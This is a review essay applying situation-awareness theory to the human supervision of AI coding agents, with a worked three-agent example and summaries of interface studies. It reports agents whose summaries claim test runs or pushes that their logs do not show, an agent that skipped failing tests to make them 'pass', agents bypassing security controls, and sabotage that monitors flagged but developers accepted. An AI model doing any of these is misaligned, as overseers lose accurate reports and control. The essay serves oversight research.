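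Endsley also distinguishes transparency from explainability. An explanation gives the reasons for a system's behaviour and mainly improves the user's mental model. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), an American expert report on military uses of AI, adds that explanations can help with the current decision if there is time to read them. Pilots often don't have that time, but a developer can pause an agent to read its explanation.

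### The agent-transparency model of 2014

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, introduced the transparency model whose tests Skraaning and colleagues later reviewed. It sorts what an interface should show about an agent into three levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account
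- **Level 3:** the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are, and how uncertain the predictions are

The levels resemble Endsley's, but they describe information on a display rather than what a person knows. A display can show a forecast of an agent's next ten actions while the agent's supervisor, busy elsewhere, has no Level 3 SA. Chen and colleagues also don't require each level to build on the one below. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Consistent with this, Vogl and colleagues later found that a display with more detail about the automation increased aviators' workload.

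Chen and colleagues expect greater transparency to lower people's trust in an unreliable agent, because they can see how it is doing. In an experiment described in the National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), adding an agent's reasoning to the display increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct rejection by another 14% but correct use by only 2%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, uncertainty is especially worth showing to a supervisor, whose main job is to catch bad actions. Effects on situation awareness are less consistent. Nine of the 17 studies in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, measured it, and transparency either improved it or made no difference.

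The 2014 model mostly covers the supervisor's situation awareness of the agent. Chen and colleagues added teammates' roles and goals in a 2018 version, but a designer who starts from the agent can still overlook facts about the work that the agent doesn't have.

### A worked analysis for three coding agents

The following GDTA is an invented illustration. A real one would need interviews with developers. In this example, one developer supervises three agents. Agent A is moving customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one, Agent B is fixing a fault in the payment page, and Agent C is writing automated tests for both changes.

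The overall goal is to deliver the right changes without harming the people who use the software. Four main goals come under it, each with one subgoal shown here:

- **1. Get the work that was asked for.** 1.1 Keep each agent within its task.
- **2. Prevent lasting damage.** 2.1 Control actions that can't be reversed.
- **3. Release only sound work.** 3.1 Find faults before customers do.
- **4. Keep all the work moving.** 4.1 Deal with problems before they spread.

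| Decision | Level 1 SA | Level 2 SA | Level 3 SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far has this agent moved from what I asked for? (1.1) | The request, the agent's current goal, the files it has changed | Changes that the request doesn't explain | Where the current plan will lead, the cost of correcting it later |
| Is this agent about to do something that cannot be undone? (2.1) | The next command and its target, the time of the last backup, changes since then | What the command would destroy for good | When it will run, what will stop working afterwards |
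| What must I still check before accepting this work? (3.1) | Tests run on the final version, their results, later edits | Parts that no test covers, claims without evidence | Faults that customers would meet if those parts are wrong |
| Which agent should I deal with first? (4.1) | Each agent's state, its waiting time, its requests for approval | Which problem is holding up or endangering other work | How soon each problem will become harder to fix |

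Jones and Endsley would probably reword the second decision because it is a yes-or-no question, but a worried developer would phrase it this way.

Suppose that at 14:00 Agent A is about to delete the old table. Its latest message is "All addresses copied", which was true when it copied them at 10:00. Customers change 15 addresses an hour, and the software still saves the changes in the old table. The last backup was at 02:00.

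Those times, the rate of change and the waiting command are the Level 1 facts. At Level 2, the developer understands that 60 address changes (4 × 15) exist only in the old table, so deleting it would destroy them. At Level 3, the developer projects that the payment page will fail as soon as the old table is deleted, because Agent B has not yet switched the page to the new table.

The developer needs all three kinds of awareness to see this. Taskwork SA covers the 60 changes, agent SA covers the waiting command, and teamwork SA covers the payment page's reliance on the old table. An interface could show Agent A's full plan, reasoning and predictions and still omit the 60 changes, because Agent A has no information about them. A better interface would query the database and display "60 address changes exist only in this table" beside the approval button.

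### Goals that shift during the work

An analyst drawing a GDTA chart assumes that the goals can be written down before the work starts. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that agents weaken this assumption and others that shared awareness depends on. An agent revises its plan as it works, so nobody can know its full course of action in advance. Its output may be fluent but have little evidence to support it. Its priorities may also change between sessions because its model, instructions, tools or memory have changed.

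The supervisor's job therefore changes at each level. Perception includes noticing that a plan has changed direction. Comprehension includes judging whether the way the agent has divided up the task still makes sense. Projection includes comparing the future the supervisor expects with the one the agent is working towards.

Lou and colleagues use the term "oversight decoupling" for a state in which the person and the agent agree about the current situation, but the person has lost track of how the agent makes decisions. They also argue that repeated corrections may not bring the two closer together, because an early misunderstanding can shape every later step and a correction can go out of date when the agent's priorities change.

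Their paper makes a theoretical argument without an experiment, and it overstates how much has changed. Pilots' goals also change during a flight, and Endsley never treated awareness as something a person acquires once. But the argument about decoupling fits the worked example, where the developer and Agent A could agree that the copying had finished and still disagree about whether the job included deleting the old table.

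An analyst can add "the agent's current goal, and when it last changed" to the chart. This helps the supervisor notice a new goal, but the chart won't list the information needed to judge a goal that nobody anticipated. Lou and colleagues suggest making the agent ask for permission again before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work. This rule doesn't depend on the supervisor noticing the change in time.

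### Few experts, and agents that keep changing

The airline analysis relied on pilots with more than a decade of experience. Nobody has supervised today's coding agents for nearly that long, and some of what people learned from earlier models may no longer be true.

This affects some parts of the chart more than others. Database administrators have known for decades what makes a deletion dangerous, so the analyst can interview them about taskwork SA in the usual way. People who have led software teams can help with teamwork SA, though an agent may fail in ways that a colleague wouldn't. The requirements for agent SA are the least certain, so the analyst should treat them as provisional, check them against logs and incident reports, and repeat the interviews after a major model change.

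Such changes also blur the method's distinction between fixed knowledge and SA requirements. The chart for a pilot leaves out what the autopilot can do because the pilot learns it in training. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, noted that learning systems may change every day, week or month, and concluded that designers "can't just train once and be done". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) calls for new training with every update to AI software in safety-critical uses, which would be hard to sustain if the software changed weekly.

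Even a record of updates may miss some changes in an agent's behaviour. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. For example, an agent that keeps memories between sessions may behave differently from one week to the next without a declared update, so an old test result can stop applying unnoticed.

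The analyst should therefore add the agent's abilities to the chart. The developer needs to know which model is running, what has changed since they last used it, and how it has performed on similar work since then. These items fit easily into a GDTA, but somebody has to keep the performance record up to date, or it will encourage the developer to trust the current agent based on how an earlier version performed.

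### Agents that act faster than people can read

Suppose each of the three agents takes an action every five seconds, for a total of 36 actions a minute. If the developer needs ten seconds to read and understand each one, reviewing a minute of the agents' work takes six minutes. Richard and colleagues add that when agents delegate to other agents, the operator has less time between a failure and its consequences.

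A requirement on the chart may thus be correct but impossible to meet in time. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes a different role for such cases. The person watches the automation's overall behaviour and can switch it off or change its instructions, but is not expected to catch an error before it happens. This role is reasonable for edits that a developer can reverse, but the person would act too late to prevent the deletion of the old table.

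The designer can sort the decisions by whether the action can wait. If an action is irreversible, the software should hold the command until the developer has had time to understand it. In a collection of real coding sessions described below, 1,148 of 355,942 actions, or about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands. At 36 actions a minute, holding only those would interrupt the developer about once every nine minutes.

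That figure is probably too low, because the pattern matched only a few kinds of command, such as forcibly overwriting the shared copy of the code or deleting whole folders. It might miss the deletion of a database table or an email to every customer. A longer list of patterns would catch more but cause more interruptions, which could lead to the alert fatigue seen in hospitals.

### When the agent writes the evidence

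The fuel gauge at Portland was coarse, but it did not depend on the captain's account of the flight. A supervisor can read an agent's trace, the record of its steps, reasons and results, but the agent writes much of that record itself.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared what coding agents said with what they did in 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects. From each session, the researchers took the agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically. They used a language model to extract the planned steps and the claims in the reports, and sorted everything into six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

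The reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions, but this mainly shows that reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The scoring matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfect report with four claims would have covered only 7% of 59 actions. A statement such as "I updated all the address forms" would count as one action, however many files the agent had changed.

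More worryingly, the reports gave little sign of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions, so a developer can't use a report's completeness to decide which work to inspect.

On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. This is often sensible, since an agent learns about the code as it works, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between departing from the plan and later correction by the developer. However, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). This measure compares sequences of broad action types, so it doesn't prove that agents reported abandoned steps as done, but it suggests that a developer who checks a report against the plan may be reassured by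 a match and miss a difference recorded in the log.

The individual cases are the clearest evidence. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command to do so. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. The sample was not representative, so this proportion isn't an error rate for all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true, since tests, for instance, might have run automatically elsewhere.

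A basic rule of GDTA is that the chart should leave out how operators obtain information. This can be a problem when the operator supervises an AI agent, because "test results" from the program that ran the tests are different evidence from "test results" in the agent's summary. A chart that doesn't distinguish them could lead to a display that repeats the agent's mistakes. The analyst can keep the rule and add "what supports this claim" as a requirement, much as Endsley listed confidence in information for imagery analysts.

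Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a similar change to the interface. It would show the plan, log and report together, link each claimed result to the action that verified it, and mark any result that no action verified. In the worked example, "All addresses copied" would link to a comparison of the two tables. If the last comparison was at 10:00, the developer would see that the claim was four hours old.

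### The ironies of AI

Endsley had already described why an agent's account of its work is hard to judge. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* takes its title from Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation, *Ironies of Automation*, and adds five ironies specific to AI:

1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its failings.
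4. The more intelligent and obscure it is, the less people can tell what its limits and biases are and when to use it.
5. The more natural its language is, the less people can tell how far to trust it.

The fifth matters most to someone reading an agent's reports. People usually judge information by its source, its age, the conditions that produced it, and whether it is noisy or conflicts with other data. A well-written sentence based on a blurred radar image may not seem uncertain, even though the image itself does. An AI system can also combine good and bad sources in one paragraph without showing which parts came from which.

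Endsley's evidence for this irony is weaker than the reasoning. It includes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false accounts on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test measured how often an early chatbot was wrong, not whether readers could tell. The argument also applies only to text shown without its sources. An interface can restore the missing cues by attaching the time, origin and supporting record to each claim, as in the address example.

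Endsley's remarks on AI's abilities are out of date. In the 2023 paper, she wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase stored information and predict the next words, and she expected that AI would not take over whole tasks. Developers now hand whole tasks to agents that plan the work, write the software, run it and correct their own mistakes. The first irony no longer holds as Endsley stated it, although capable agents still make errors that somebody has to catch.

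The other four don't depend on AI being weak. The second still holds because models keep changing and their workings remain hard to inspect. Developers can now ask an agent to explain itself, but the explanation is more text from the same agent. The third becomes more serious as agents improve, as the automation conundrum predicts. In the fourth, Endsley was thinking mainly of biased training data, but a system's limits are hard to know for other reasons too. For example, an agent that rarely fails gives its supervisor few chances to learn where it fails.

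Greater accuracy reduces the harm from the fifth irony because fewer of the fluent statements are false, but it doesn't help the supervisor find the false ones. If one report in 100 contains a serious error, a developer who reads all 100 equally quickly will probably miss it. The developer needs the interface to show which claims have no evidence.

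## Testing the design principles on interfaces for supervising AI agents

Researchers have begun to test displays that help people check the work of AI agents, and some of these displays closely follow Endsley's principles. The evidence for SAOD is indirect, because none of the interfaces below came from a GDTA and none of the experiments used SAGAT. The designers mostly got their ideas by interviewing users or watching them miss errors, so a good result can support a principle without showing that designers need the full method to arrive at it.

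### Organising the work by goal instead of by step

Endsley wants displays organised around goals, but an agent's trace usually lists its steps in order. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

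*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Endsley's advice to identify missing information explicitly applies here, because an estimated price looks like a real one.

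The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can still include a misread price, and a flowchart doesn't prompt anyone to check for one. A list of requirements at least draws attention to what the answer has to satisfy, so the result favours organising by goal. But each format came with different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. People also took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with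 the other two formats, and went back to the full trace more often to understand the context.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface that would arrange an agent's actions by goal and sub-goal and show how they relate to the user's "mandate", meaning how the user expects the agent to carry out the task. The user would then oversee changes to the terms of the task instead of approving one action at a time.

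They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and sorted the failures that users described into 23 types. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios illustrating these types. Users rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (correlation −0.61). Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and reporting actions that the agent never took. They did not build or test the interface itself.

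These ratings are a good reason to look for better displays, but they only measure how noticeable people expect a failure to be. Someone who has never noticed a failure will say they have never experienced it, so a survey can't measure how often people miss one. The proposed display also needs a way to match each action to the goal it serves. If the agent does the matching, it may file an unrequested change under a goal the user approved. The ecological map of an agent's goals has the same weakness.

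### Faster checks, but just as many missed errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used this display for four answers and an ordinary trace for the other four.

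The table gives the main results. Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

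The 41-second saving applies only to errors that people caught. Over all the answers, they saved about 12 seconds. With so few participants, the plausible range for the 41-second saving includes zero, and the range for the difference in confidence only just excludes it.

The accuracy figures slightly overstate the benefit of the new display. Participants saw 24 wrong answers with each display, and the published averages imply that they missed 11 with each. Accuracy improved only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

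The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The display therefore presented the agent's unchecked claims as conclusions. It resembled the fuel display that counted down from an assumed burn rate and was easy to read but wrong. A tick could instead require a matching record from the website or database, but this study did not test that.

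The experiment may understate how much the display can help. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the displays. But half of the answers were wrong, probably a much higher share than a supervisor of current agents would see, and people who rarely find an error have less reason to look past a row of green ticks.

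### Keeping several agents in view

A developer running several agents also has to notice which one needs attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly worked this way. These developers sometimes returned to a session and found that its agent had been waiting for an answer.

ParallelPilot adds an overview to the developer's existing tools. A dashboard shows a card for each task. The card blinks yellow when the agent has a question and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. Clicking a card opens a summary or the agent's window. A separate planning screen warns when two tasks would change the same file, so the developer can run them one after the other.

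Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming jobs, or tickets, with up to 20 minutes for each set. They used ParallelPilot for one set and ordinary tools for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 | 14 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
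| Feeling in control (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 36% more tickets and 63% more per minute. The last two differences in the table were not statistically significant. Nine of the 16 developers saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify.

This is good evidence that an overview with salient signals keeps work moving. It is weaker evidence about the quality of that work, because the developers didn't have to review any code and the researchers only lightly checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code. ParallelPilot also introduced the planning screen and the dashboard together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they went back to ordinary tools,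 for instance by asking which tasks shared a file. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better planning, which a developer can do without a dashboard.

Some developers also felt they understood less with the dashboard. With ordinary tools, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, and this refreshed their memory. One said relying on the dashboard meant "giving up my internal representation". Endsley wants designers to reduce the demands on memory and to keep operators engaged, but here reducing the demands on memory seems to have made developers less engaged. These comments came from interviews, and nobody tested what the developers knew about their agents. Researchers could have used a SAGAT-style test to ask them what each agent had changed.

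Involving people earlier may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

### Approval requests and approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Like an alarm, each request interrupts the user and needs a response. Users can get so used to these requests that they approve them without looking closely. This is called approval fatigue, and it resembles alert fatigue in hospitals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. An attacker could also send a stream of harmless requests to wear down a supervisor's attention, a danger that nurses don't face.

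Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows any code in the script to run. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

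People who turn off approvals can still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enabled automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work as a whole. This approach is suitable only for actions that users can reverse.

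Designers can reduce the number of permission requests with a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. At that rate, a session that would have produced 200 requests, two of them dangerous, produces only 32. If both dangerous requests are among them, the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 6%, which gives the user more reason to read each one. But if the sandbox is set up wrongly, the agent may carry out a dangerous action without asking. The 84% figure also doesn't show whether people made better decisions about the remaining requests.

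The remaining requests could be more informative. Most agents in everyday use show the raw command on a single line, so the user has to work out what it would do. A designer following Endsley's principles would show the consequence instead, such as "deletes 40 files, 12 of which have no backup". Adding the agent's reasoning may help less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped this reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

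Even a clear warning may not stop developers from accepting malicious code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitoring system explicitly warned developers, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A warning attracts attention, but developers also need a quick way to confirm that the code is dangerous.

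*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of how well software can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption about an incomplete request, and locate the evidence for each one. A short list of such choices would be easier to review than a full trace, but the test does not measure whether people who receive the list make better decisions.

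### Warnings that a supervisor can feel

Supervisors whose eyes are busy might also benefit from signals to another sense, as Endsley recommends. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. In their study, 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles approached at almost the same time. They watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show where each vehicle was, or did both.

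People rated their own awareness with SART after every trial. For the drone, the average score was 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. For the car, it was 21.3 with the cameras alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. The vest did not significantly change workload.

Participants rated themselves more aware of the situation with the vest alone and the screens off than when they could see it, which illustrates the weakness of self-ratings. They also reported how many vehicles had approached and from where, but the researchers did not use the accuracy of these reports as an outcome measure.

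The comparison also favoured the vest because it indicated every hazard correctly, while the camera views had no markings. An arrow on the screen might have worked just as well. A vehicle approaching from the left also corresponds to an obvious place on the body, unlike a misleading report from an agent. A vibration or sound could alert a coding agent's developer that something needs attention, but the developer would still have to read the details.

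### What interface design cannot supply

Even with a good display, a supervisor has to know what to look for. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the allowed range and the agent appeared to have passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

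Once designers know about this mistake, they can easily display the number of flies included in the average. A GDTA with the scientists might have identified that requirement beforehand. But a supervisor who didn't know why every fly mattered could see "flies included: 1" and still approve the result.

In another example from the laboratory, the lead researcher checked the analysis by plotting the movement of a walking fly's two front legs as lines on one graph. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, in which a few signals help the user recognise a failure while there is still time to act. However, the graph would still look normal if every label shifted by one frame, which could happen if the agent moved data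 between two programming languages that number video frames differently.

Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, supervisors must understand it, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button only lets them intervene. The organisation using the agent has to give supervisors enough time, training, authority and expertise. Otherwise they become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

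Interviews with developers support the point about time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents. They set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. That shortcut can fail badly. When one of the Reddit users quoted by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped.

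Both studies are small and closely related. Passi worked on both, the fieldwork describes one laboratory, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. Neither study measured whether supervisors with more time or authority caught more errors. The argument is still convincing, because some of these limits don't depend on the display. For example, a developer with 20 minutes for an hour-long review has to skip most of it, and one who finds a serious fault but can't delay the release can only report it.

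Better design can reduce the time a review needs, but it doesn't determine what people do with the time saved. Developers using ParallelPilot ran an average peak of 3.25 agents at once, compared with 2.31 with ordinary tools. This was reasonable in an experiment about completing tickets. In a company that rewards output, developers may also use the saved time to run more agents, leaving no extra time to check each agent's work.

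### How far the evidence supports each principle

In the table, "supported" means that people did better with an interface that applied the principle. "Supported in part" means that results were mixed, or that ignoring the principle causes problems but no one has yet shown that applying it can fix them. Only one principle is graded as supported, and that grade is based on one study of short tasks and applies to keeping work moving rather than catching bad work.

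| Principle | Evidence from the supervision of AI agents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an overview in sight and make urgent changes stand out | Developers completed more tickets and reported noticing more often when agents needed help | Supported |
| Organise information around goals | People caught more errors with a list of requirements than with a flowchart, but on different tasks | Supported in part |
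| Show Level 2 information directly | People caught errors sooner but missed just as many, with more confidence | Supported in part |
| Identify missing information | Users overlooked estimated prices; a display that marked unknown items did not reduce missed errors | Supported in part |
| Remove alerts that need no action | Frequent requests lead users to approve everything automatically; no test of whether fewer requests improve decisions | Supported in part |
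| Help people confirm an alert | Uninformative requests contributed to 31 incidents; no test of better ones | Supported in part |
| Keep the operator engaged | Some developers felt they understood less when a dashboard did the tracking; no test of a remedy | Supported in part |
| Show Level 3 information directly | None of these studies tested it separately | Untested |
| Use more than one sense | Tested only with simulated vehicles and self-rated awareness | Untested |
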